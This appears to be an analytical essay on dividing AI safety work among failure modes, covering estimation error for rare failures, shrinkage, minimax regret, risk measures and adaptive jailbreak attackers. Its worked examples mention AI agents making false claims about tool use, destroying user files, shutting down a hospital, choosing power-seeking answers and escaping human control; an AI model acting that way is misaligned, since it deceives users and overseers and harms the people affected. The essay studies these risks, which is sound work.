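
If the true probability is one in 10 billion, a tenfold underestimate loses about 9% of the achievable harm reduction and a tenfold overestimate loses 35%. The largest losses are in the bottom row, where the shutdown is more likely than the developer thinks. A tenfold underestimate there loses about 829,000 units of harm reduction.

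Much smaller errors also change the plan. The shutdown gets no time if its estimate is more than 2.3 times too low, and the whole budget if it is more than 3.7 times too high. Its share is this sensitive because returns to work on it hardly diminish. After ten months, another month is still worth 82% as much as the first. Errors matter less where returns fall quickly. For example, doubling the estimated probability of false claims would raise their share only from 2.0 months to 3.3.

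Direct sampling is accurate enough if it finds ten or more failures. OpenAI's replayed conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a set risk level, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut their mean error from 0.80 orders of magnitude (a factor of 6.3) to 0.38 (a factor of 2.4). So much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test set, and a developer can reduce that part by testing more.

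For much rarer events, the best-checked results come from Yang and colleagues. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more common, then use the copy as the source for importance sampling. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they estimated events with known probabilities below one in 10 million, using 128 responses per event after the retraining. On average across those events, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. This is a large advance on direct sampling, which would nearly always have returned zero, but it is still too imprecise to settle whether the shutdown should get ten months of work or none.

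Errors distort the division of effort only when they change the estimated probabilities of different failure modes by different factors. If every estimate is five times too high, the estimated risk reduction from additional work on each failure mode is also five times too high, so the best division stays the same.

### The optimiser's curse

Random, unbiased errors can still mislead a developer who ranks failure modes by their estimates. The top-ranked failure mode probably got there partly because its estimate was too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

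Suppose ten failure modes are equally likely, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about three). The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.77 orders of magnitude. The highest estimate is therefore typically about six times too high, and the lowest about six times too low. The developer would typically see a 35-fold difference between two equally likely failure modes. With 30 failure modes, the highest estimate would typically be about ten times too high.

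The curse weakens when the true values are far apart. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of one. (A simulation error had made the overestimates in the original paper too small.)

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
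|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and each failure mode is ten times as common as the next, a gap of two standard deviations, the developer would identify the most common one 92% of the time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have a mean error of 0.8 orders, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one if the errors are roughly bell-shaped. With the same tenfold gaps, the developer would then be right 73% of the time. Their worst-query forecasts have a mean error of 1.7 orders, and with those the developer would be right only a little over half the time.

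Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the chosen option may still be the best one even though its estimate is too optimistic. This is a fair defence of relying on the estimates when the developer has to pick one option and all the estimates are equally noisy. It doesn't apply to dividing a budget, because the size of each share depends on the size of each estimate.

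If the ten equally likely failure modes from the earlier example are also equally harmful, and work on each removes harm as quickly as work on destroyed files does, a developer with ten months would do best to spend one month on each. With typical errors in the estimates, the allocation rule would give about five months to the top-ranked failure mode, share the other five among the next three, and give nothing to the remaining six. That removes 27% less harm than the equal split, which needs no estimates.

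The distortion is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half of the estimates had errors four times as large as the others. The project with the highest estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored that half and chose the project with the highest estimate from the rest would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

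Errors are likely to be equally uneven across failure modes. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Their worst-query forecasts for these answers were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for dangerous instructions, partly because the probabilities were much larger. If a developer ranked both kinds of failure together, the kind with less accurate estimates would tend to rank higher.

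### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the developer would have expected before measuring, and to pull harder when the measurement is noisier. They call this "disciplined skepticism". For probabilities, the natural scale is the logarithm. If V is the measured log-probability and μ is the value expected beforehand, the corrected value is

v = αV + (1 − α)μ, with α = 1/(1 + σ_e²/σ_t²).

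Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and σ_t is the standard deviation of the true values across failure modes. Suppose failure modes of a certain kind typically have a probability of one in a million, with a σ_t of one order of magnitude, and a test gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for one of them. If σ_e is half an order of magnitude, α is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is about one in 25,000. If σ_e is two orders of magnitude, α is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is about one in 400,000. In the example with ten equally likely failure modes, σ_t and therefore α are zero, so the correction restores the equal split.

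When titotal applied the same correction to the simulated charities, the noisier half no longer dominated. A well-measured project had the highest corrected estimate 90% of the time, and the choice between well-measured and noisier projects was right about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

Shrinking the logarithm of a probability gives its median, but expected harm depends on its mean, so the estimates must be converted before they go into the allocation rule. When a probability could lie anywhere within several orders of magnitude, the high possibilities pull the mean well above the median. For the two corrected estimates above, the means are about one in 15,000 and one in 48,000. The noisy measurement then counts for about a third as much as the precise one, instead of a sixteenth. A developer who uses the medians will neglect the failure modes it knows least about.

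The correction depends on σ_e and σ_t, and titotal thinks both are hard to estimate for charities because nobody observes a project's true effect. An AI developer can estimate them somewhat more easily, since it can repeat a test on the same model and see how much the results vary. If ten log-estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1 and repeated tests suggest an error (σ_e) of 0.5, the true spread (σ_t) is about √(1.1² − 0.5²), or 0.98. Gelman and two co-authors proposed a fuller version, hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the spread and the individual values together.

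Repeating an estimate reveals only its random error, though. Yang and colleagues warn that if the source used for importance sampling mostly misses one way a failure happens, repeated estimates will usually agree and be too low. The apparent error is then too small, so the formula would give the estimate too much weight.

Other difficulties on titotal's list also apply to AI failures. Errors may be correlated, as they would be if one judge scored every failure mode, which makes the curse milder and the correction too strong. The errors may also have fatter tails than a bell curve. And a developer may already have discounted a doubtful result, in which case applying the full correction would count part of the same doubt twice. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, makes this kind of discount when it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the main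 evidence comes largely from follow-ups to one experiment.

There is some evidence that shrinkage works outside simulations. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The correction is harder to check for rare AI failures, because few of them have a known true rate. A developer could calibrate it on failures that occur once in 10,000 uses, but would have to assume that errors behave similarly for failures that occur once in 10 billion. Shrinkage also understates the rate of any failure mode that really is far more common than the rest, which is the most harmful kind of mistake in the table of plans.

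### Failures that have never appeared

If 10,000 runs produce no failure, the developer still has to enter a number in the allocation rule. It could use the observed rate, which is zero, or the 95% upper bound, which is one in 3,300 by the rule of three. The posterior mean lies between these and depends on what the developer believed before testing. If it considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the mean is about one in 10,000. If it gave equal weight to each order of magnitude from one in a trillion up to certainty, the mean is about one in 180,000. The second prior is more sensible for failures that the developer already expects to be rare, but the 18-fold difference between the means comes entirely from the choice of prior.

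The mean is the right number for dividing effort, because expected harm is an average. An estimate of zero is right only if the failure can't happen, for instance because the agent can't access the tool it would need.

A developer can ignore a failure mode without knowing its true rate if it would deserve no time even at the upper bound on that rate. In the invented example, a month of work was worth about 18,400 units at the margin. For another failure that does one unit of harm each time and responds to work the way file destruction does, about 49,000 clean runs would be enough to show that it deserves no time. If that failure did 2,000 units of harm each time, the developer would need about 98 million clean runs.

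Upper bounds are a poor basis for dividing effort, as they are for ranking, because they favour whatever the developer has tested least. Suppose the developer had run the agent a million times without a hospital shutdown. The upper bound would be three in a million, 30,000 times the probability in the example, so the shutdown would get all ten months. The developer would need more than eight billion runs without a shutdown before the bound was low enough for any other failure mode to get time. A team that wanted a larger budget could also keep its bound high by not testing.

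The mean has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the developer starts by giving equal weight to each order of magnitude of the failure rate, the mean after 1,000 clean runs is about one in 20,000, nine times higher than after 10,000 clean runs. The higher estimate is reasonable because the developer knows less about a failure mode it has tested less. But another 9,000 runs may cost far less than a month of a researcher's time, so it is often better to test more before trying to fix anything.

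### When the method itself may be wrong

All of this assumes that the estimation method works. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens when it might not. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Allowing for the possibility that it isn't,

P(event) = P(event | sound) · P(sound) + P(event | unsound) · P(unsound).

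In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

For the hospital shutdown, suppose the developer's estimate is one in 10 billion and it used importance sampling. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the source misses the main way in which shutdowns happen. In that case it would guess a probability of one in 10 million. The overall probability is

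0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or 11 times the estimate. That is enough to move the shutdown from 4.1 months to all ten. Improving the estimate would hardly help: if the estimator had returned one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a billion.

Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a survey that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider that took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. With one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. Two other researchers did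 find a gap in it, after the collider had been running for five years. The literature on tail estimates also contains errors, such as a sign error in the derivation by Jones and colleagues, though it doesn't seem to have affected their results.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a Gumbel forecast, the theory is that extremes follow one of three shapes, the model is the assumption that this behaviour follows the Gumbel shape, and the calculation includes the code that fits the line. The theory is well established, so most of the doubt should be about the model and the code.

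When an estimate is as low as one in 10 billion, doubt about the method pushes the overall probability up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that for moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as well make the true probability lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a far more extreme figure in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for such a number to describe the real risk.

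A second objection is that some chance of a flaw always remains. The reply, which is more useful to a developer, is that a second, independent argument reduces that chance. Suppose the developer estimates the shutdown again by a method that also has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, unrelated to the first, and gets the same answer. The chance that both methods are flawed is one in 10,000, so the overall probability of the shutdown falls to about 1.1 in 10 billion, and preventing it gets about 4.5 months of work. Two estimators that rely on the same judge or the same less safe variant would not give this benefit, because one flaw could affect both.

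The weak point of the argument for dividing effort is P(event | unsound). Ord and colleagues admit that this term is usually the hardest to estimate, and in the hospital example a guess at its value decided the whole budget. If the developer makes the same guess for every failure mode, all those with estimates well below about one in a billion end up with nearly the same probability. The tail estimates then no longer affect their order, which depends on how harmful each one is and how much working on it would help.

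### Measuring first

Measurement uses staff time and compute that could otherwise go to the work it is meant to guide. The *value of information* is how much better the decision is expected to turn out if the developer measures first.

Suppose the developer thinks the probability of a shutdown is equally likely to be one in 100 billion, one in 10 billion or one in a billion. The mean is 3.7 in 10 billion, just above the level at which the best plan is to spend all ten months on the shutdown. Without more information, the developer should therefore choose that plan, which removes about 671,000 units in expectation (the average of the last column in the table of plans). If the developer could learn the true probability first, it would use the best plan in each row, for an average of about 782,000. The information is therefore worth about 111,000 units, and getting it would be worthwhile if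 it took less than about 1.7 of the ten months.

Real measurements contain errors. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time, its value would fall to about 40,000 units, and it would be worth only about 0.6 months of effort. After a result of one in 100 billion, the developer should still spend about 4.9 months on the shutdown, because there would still be a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a billion.

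The developer may have no workable test for distinguishing a failure probability of one in a billion from one in 10 billion. Direct sampling would take about three billion runs, which would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each. Cheaper estimators might be able to distinguish the two, but nobody has validated them at such low probabilities on anything like a real agent.

Measurement has no value if every plausible answer leads to the same plan. If the developer knew that the probability of a shutdown was between one in a billion and one in 100 million, it would spend all ten months on the shutdown whatever the exact value. The same reasoning applies to k, the rate at which work reduces a risk. Automated trials like those Chen and colleagues ran take few resources, so for failures common enough to have a benchmark, measuring k may be more worthwhile than measuring the probability.

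### Dividing the test runs

Once a developer has set its testing budget, it has to decide how to divide the test runs. The standard rule in survey statistics is Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of the total for a population with several parts. It assigns runs to each part in proportion to the part's size times the standard deviation of a single observation within it.

For a rare failure with probability p, that standard deviation is about √p. In the earlier example, an agent destroys data in one in 10,000 of the risky 0.1% of coding sessions. If it also does so in one in 100 million of the rest, Neyman allocation would give the risky sessions about 9% of the runs, 90 times their share of use. It would need about a ninth as many runs as sampling in proportion to use to reach the same precision.

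The rule can also divide runs among failure modes. The estimate of total expected harm is most precise when each mode gets runs in proportion to h√p, where h is the harm per failure. In the invented example, this gives an odd division of a billion runs.

| Failure mode | Runs | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about tool use | 99,000 | 9.9 |
| Destroyed user files | 6.3 million | 0.6 |
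| Hospital shutdown | 994 million | 0.1 |

The rule assigns more than 99% of the runs to testing for the shutdown, because most of the uncertainty about total harm comes from it. Those runs would probably find nothing. But the developer wants to divide effort well, and runs help with that only if they might change the plan. Moving a tenth of these runs to testing for destroyed files would barely affect the chance of seeing a shutdown, and would on average find about ten more cases of destroyed files.

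Neyman allocation also needs a rough value of p in advance, normally from a small pilot test. If the pilot finds no failures and the developer enters zero, the failure mode gets no further runs and its estimate stays at zero. Entering the mean instead avoids this. With importance sampling, the developer should replace √p with the standard deviation of a single weighted result, which may be much smaller if the source is good.

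Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on a red-teaming budget, but only to choose which of two models should write the attack prompts. They compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. A budget might buy, for example, 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model to forecast which option would produce the single most effective prompt.

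The test put the whole budget into one model or the other rather than dividing it, and the search in either case was for the same dangerous instructions. A developer dividing red-teaming hours between leaked addresses and deleted files would need to compare failures that cause different harms. It would also need to know what it could fix after finding them, and it can't learn that from the most effective prompt.

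## What the method assumes about choice under risk

The allocation rule minimises total expected harm. A developer whose estimates were all correct could still have reason to reject the result, because adding up expected harms makes sense only under certain assumptions:

- One scale fits every harm, and harms add up.
- Only the average outcome matters, not how bad the worst outcomes are.
- The average harm per failure is finite and does not depend on guesses about extreme cases.
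- Each failure has a single probability that the developer can act on.
- The risks do not change in response to where the developer puts its effort.
- The list of failure modes is complete.

### One scale for every harm

In the invented example, a hospital shutdown counts as 10 million times as harmful as one false claim about tool use. This ratio is a moral judgement, and it affects the division of effort as strongly as the probabilities do. The developer would spend none of its ten months on shutdowns if it thought one was as bad as 4 million false claims, and all ten if it thought one was as bad as 40 million.

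Any such ratio assumes that some number of trivial deceptions can be as bad as one death, which some people would reject. But if preventing deaths always came first, no safety work would go toward reducing false claims as long as more work could lower the chance of a shutdown by even one in a trillion. Few people live by that rule, since they accept a tiny risk of death when they drive to the cinema.

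Economists use choices like this to estimate the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of dying. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) puts this rate very roughly at 100 times a person's annual consumption, so 1% of a year's consumption would compensate someone for an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death. A developer could start from such figures when comparing destroyed files with deaths. Weitzman presumes that the equivalent rate for the loss of civilisation is much higher, but considers it far more uncertain.

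Adding up small harms can also misstate the total even when they aren't being compared with a catastrophe. Part of the damage from false claims is lost trust, which doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of claims. If users stopped believing anything the model wrote, a million false claims might do far more than a million times the harm of one.

A developer could give minor and catastrophic harms separate budgets and rank only within each. This avoids comparing the two kinds directly, but the budgets still imply a ratio of how bad they are, which the developer would at least be able to defend. For instance, reserving five of the ten months for the shutdown is the best plan only if one shutdown is as bad as about 12 million false claims.

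### Average harm and the worst outcomes

Suppose a developer expects false claims to cause 100,000 units of harm next year, and thinks there is a 1% chance of a hospital shutdown that would cause 10 million units. It has time for one project. Project A would remove 60% of the harm from false claims, and project B would halve the chance of a shutdown. Project A removes more expected harm, 60,000 units compared with 50,000, but leaves the chance of a shutdown at 1%.

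Investors who worry about large losses often use measures other than the average. *Value at risk* at level α is the smallest amount that the loss has at least probability α of not exceeding. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. If L is the total harm, then

CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

If α is zero, CVaR equals expected harm. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out that CVaR captures dangers beyond the value at risk and that it is coherent, meaning it meets several consistency conditions. One of these is that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

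The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility takes a different approach. For an option with a worse outcome w and a better outcome b, where b has probability p, the value is

w + r(p) · (b − w).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A person who avoids risk has r(p) below p, so the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less. The table uses r(p) = p² and treats the harm from false claims as certain.

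| Measure of harm | After project A | After project B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 140,000 | 150,000 | A |
| Value at risk, 95% | 40,000 | 100,000 | A |
| CVaR, 95% | 2.04 million | 1.1 million | B |
| CVaR, 99% | 10.04 million | 5.1 million | B |
| CVaR, 99.9% | 10.04 million | 10.1 million | A |
| Risk-weighted harm | 239,000 | 200,000 | B |

Value at risk leaves out the shutdown, which falls outside the 95% of cases it covers. CVaR includes it and favours project B at 95% and 99%, but favours A at 99.9%. Project B halves the chance of a shutdown to 0.5%, but the worst 0.1% of cases are all shutdowns whichever project the developer chooses, so CVaR at 99.9% does not reflect that reduction. A developer who used CVaR would have to choose α with care, and one level might not suit every failure mode.

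Risk-weighted utility avoids this problem. With r(p) = p², it roughly doubles the weight of a rare catastrophe, no matter how rare it is. In the invented example with three failure modes, this would raise the shutdown's share from 4.1 months to about seven.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak concludes that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) disagrees. He accepts that people may avoid risk in choices about their own lives, but thinks that anyone choosing for others should maximise expected welfare. A developer is choosing for others, so Snowden's argument supports the allocation rule. But one could argue that people should be more cautious when risking other people's lives than when risking their own.

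It is also unclear which project a cautious developer should choose. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst outcomes from wanting to avoid making no difference. A developer with the first aim would favour project B, while one with the second would favour A, because B has a 99.5% chance of changing nothing.

The simplest way for a developer to allow for risk aversion is to include it in the harm per failure. If a harm of 10 million units per failure already reflects the view that one large disaster is worse than many small harms of the same total size, also using CVaR or risk-weighted utility would count risk aversion twice.

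### Harms with no stable average

Some harms vary so much that their average depends almost entirely on the largest cases. Suppose the chance that an incident does more than h units of harm is 1/√h. If harm is capped at a million units, the average is about 2,000. If the cap is 100 million, the average is about 20,000, and with no cap it is infinite.

Past incidents would be a poor guide to this average. With 100 incidents on record, there is a 90% chance that none caused more than a million units of harm. In that case, the recorded average would typically be at most about 1,000, which is one-twentieth of the true average under the 100 million limit.

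Weitzman argues that catastrophes can create this problem even when the underlying process follows a bell curve. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. People estimate the width from a limited number of observations and average over the widths that remain possible. The result is a Student-t distribution, which has a fatter tail, so the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. This rise eventually outweighs the fall in probability, making the expected value of an extra unit infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite number of them.

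Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a lower limit on consumption. The limit depends on the rate at which society would give up consumption to reduce its risk of destruction. If that rate is 100 times consumption, the limit is about 1% of current consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" shows that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without bound as the rate rises. Cutting off the tail of the distribution keeps this value finite, but the value then depends on the cutoff.

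The argument does not apply where something clearly limits the damage. An agent that deletes photographs can't destroy more than the user has, and even a hospital shutdown affects a limited number of patients. A permanent loss of human control over AI is much closer to Weitzman's case, since there is no agreed upper limit on the harm.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the climate economist William Nordhaus agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions, but finds that the theorem's conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he again says that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which concern people's preferences as well as the uncertainty.

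In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman concedes that his mathematical form is somewhat arbitrary, but points out that Nordhaus's results depend on an equally uncertain choice of formula for damage at high temperatures. Many formulas fit the assumed damage from mild warming but give enormously different figures for extreme warming. For a developer, this sensitivity matters more than whether the average is infinite. In the incident example, the cap made the average finite, but raising the cap a hundredfold still raised the average tenfold.

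A related complaint is that the method will spend the whole budget on tiny probabilities of vast harm. Suppose someone proposes a failure with a probability of one in a quadrillion per use and a harm of a quadrillion units. Over a billion uses, its expected harm is a billion units, 1,000 times that of the hospital shutdown. The method would give it all ten months of work even if each month removed only 0.1% of its risk.

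The developer can ask for evidence that the work would help. In the invented example, this failure would get no time if a month of work removed 0.001% of the risk instead of 0.1%, and probably nobody could tell the two rates apart. Asking for evidence helps in this case, but if the claimed harm were large enough, the method would assign time to a failure however little of the risk the work removed. The developer could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but then it could exclude any risk by dividing it into enough separate failure modes.

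Focusing on the worst case can be just as wasteful. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises US officials for neglecting probabilities while domestic security spending rose by more than a trillion dollars over a decade. It calculates that the extra spending would be cost-effective only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded. This calculation is persuasive because people know roughly how often attacks happen, but nobody has comparable records for the loss of control over AI.

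### When no single probability is credible

When the shutdown's probability was uncertain, the developer gave equal weight to one in 100 billion, one in 10 billion and one in a billion. It might have no good grounds for those weights. People who are *ambiguity-averse* prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, and Buchak argues that this preference can also justify dividing money. But ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour work on poorly understood failures, because an unknown failure rate is a reason for precaution but also makes the benefit of the work unknown.

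*Minimax regret* is a decision rule that needs no weights. A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan would have, given the true state of the world. The decision-maker chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax as the most widely used approach in recent theoretical work on choosing policies from data. In that setting, theorists also average regret over the samples that might have produced the estimate. The largest regret often has no exact formula, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

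The table shows the regret, in units of harm, of the three earlier plans for dividing ten months.

| True probability of a shutdown per use | No time on the shutdown | 4.1 months | All ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0 | 45,000 | 236,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 26,000 | 0 | 99,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,559,000 | 829,000 | 0 |

Of these plans, spending all ten months on the shutdown has the smallest maximum regret, 236,000. The developer can reduce the maximum regret to about 167,000 by spending about 8.6 months on the shutdown and dividing the rest between the other two failure modes. A developer minimising expected harm with equal weights would instead spend all ten months on the shutdown.

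Under minimax regret, the developer does not have to weight the probabilities but still has to decide which ones to count as possible. The method ignores any evidence that some of the included values are more likely than others. Adding one in 100 million to the list would therefore raise the shutdown's share to about 9.9 months, even if the developer thought that value very unlikely.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses minimax regret to study how much of an AI lab's compute should go to safety research. His model covers the period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research, 50% into research that makes AI more capable, and 45% into serving customers.

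A regulator must choose fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. The choice can't reduce the services customers would otherwise receive during the period by more than 11.5%, or delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months. Gan compares 11,804 possible splits across 13 versions of the safety technology. In some versions, safety work is much less productive, its results protect less well against more capable models, or it also makes AI more capable. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe under a given split, compared with the best split for the same version.

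If customers can use all the compute that becomes free when the period ends, the chosen rule gives 14.5% to safety research, 50% to capability research and 35.5% to customers. Its largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. All of its regret comes from the three versions in which safety work also advances capabilities. Its regret is zero in the other ten, where more safety research helps however productive it is, so the best plan is always to do as much as the limits allow.

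When safety work also advances capabilities, better models arrive sooner, so customers lose less from the same amount of safety work. A regulator who knew this could require more of it, but a fixed rule has to keep customers' losses acceptable in every scenario. Gan calculates that finding out whether this side effect exists would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research has low productivity would not reduce it.

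This result comes from Gan's model, in which the productivity of all safety research rises or falls together. But the best division of work among failure modes depends on how k differs between them, so the result doesn't show that a developer can ignore uncertainty about productivity when choosing that division.

A rule with low regret can also leave a high risk of catastrophe. In the baseline version, the chosen rule leaves a 58% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If the danger continues after the period ends, the figure is 99%. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. He notes that measuring regret in percentage points shrinks differences between probabilities close to 100%, so another measure could favour a different rule.

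### Attackers who respond to the allocation

Misuse can shift to whatever the developer leaves unprotected. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a crime and know two jailbreaks. Jailbreak A works 10% of the time and jailbreak B 5%, so they all use A and about 100 succeed.

With the same effort, the developer can cut A's success rate to 1% or cut both A's and B's to 4%. If it cuts only A's, people would switch to B and about 50 would succeed. If it cuts both, about 40 would succeed. A developer that assumed everyone would keep using A would wrongly concentrate on A, because it would expect only ten people to succeed. The developer has to weaken the best routes together, including one that nobody used last month.

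Security agencies have set priorities for protecting US infrastructure using a formula much like the expected-harm formula. It multiplies threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that such scores can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most.

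Multiplying averages can underestimate how often attacks succeed when attackers choose their timing. Suppose a jailbreak works in one week out of ten, and people make 1,000 attempts a week on average. Multiplying these averages gives 100 successes a week. But if people make all their attempts in the weeks when the jailbreak works, they will make 10,000 attempts in each of those weeks and average 1,000 successes a week.

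Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who can choose target A or target B. An attack has a 30% chance of success on A and a 60% chance on B. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both.

Attacking B looks better, so a defender who predicts the attack from these probabilities will protect only B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker will then try A. In that case, protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

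Brown and Cox argue that a terrorist attack depends on what the attacker knows, as well as on what the analyst knows. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and judging that of an engineering failure, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox accept that the attacker's knowledge doesn't always change the decision. If the attacker's research could only move the chance of success to 40% or 80% at B, and to 25% or 35% at A, B would always be the better target and protecting only B would be right.

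Publishing a ranking of risks can make the ranking wrong. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads a defender's list of five possible attacks, ordered by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. A developer that publishes the order in which it will fix its jailbreaks could have the same problem.

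The defender can predict the attacker's best response to each possible plan and choose the plan that does best after that response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox and colleagues recommend this approach. When the defender can't predict the response, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities that fit what it knows and choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them. An AI developer could use the allocation rule for accidents and one of these methods for misuse, but it would still have to divide its budget between accidents and misuse.

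### Failures that are not on the list

Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* points out that statistical probability assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for terrorist attacks. Nobody has one for AI failures either. A developer could add an entry for "all other failures", but would have to estimate the expected harm from those failures and the rate at which safety work reduces it.

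The number of failure modes seen only once gives some indication of how common the unlisted ones are. I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation would be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 test runs reveal four failure modes that each appear once, the estimated chance of a new failure mode in the next run is four in 10,000. Over a billion similar uses, that implies up to 400,000 failures of unlisted kinds. The estimate does not measure how harmful those failures would be.

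Some general work, such as limiting an agent's permissions, making its actions reversible and responding quickly to incidents, can reduce the harm from failures that nobody has listed. Suppose a month of this work removes 5% of the harm from unlisted failures. In the invented example, the last month of effort prevented about 18,400 units of expected harm, so general work would deserve some time only if unlisted failures caused more than 368,000 units. If they caused 500,000, general work would get about 4.5 of the ten months, nearly all of them taken from work on the shutdown.

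General work usually helps with known failures too, which strengthens the case for it. If each month of general work also removed 1% of the harm remaining from the three listed failures, it would deserve time once unlisted failures caused more than about 164,000 units of harm. These calculations can't determine the right share of time for general work, because the harm from unlisted failures is a guess. But giving it no time is also a judgement, which makes sense only if the developer thinks unlisted failures do little harm or that general work hardly reduces that harm.

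### Limits on each risk instead of a ranking

The allocation rule always produces a division of effort, even when the remaining risk is too high to justify releasing the AI model. Gan's model, for example, minimises the probability of catastrophe within limits on cost and delay but sets no maximum risk, so it can select a rule that leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, whose scenario he uses, does propose a monthly risk ceiling.

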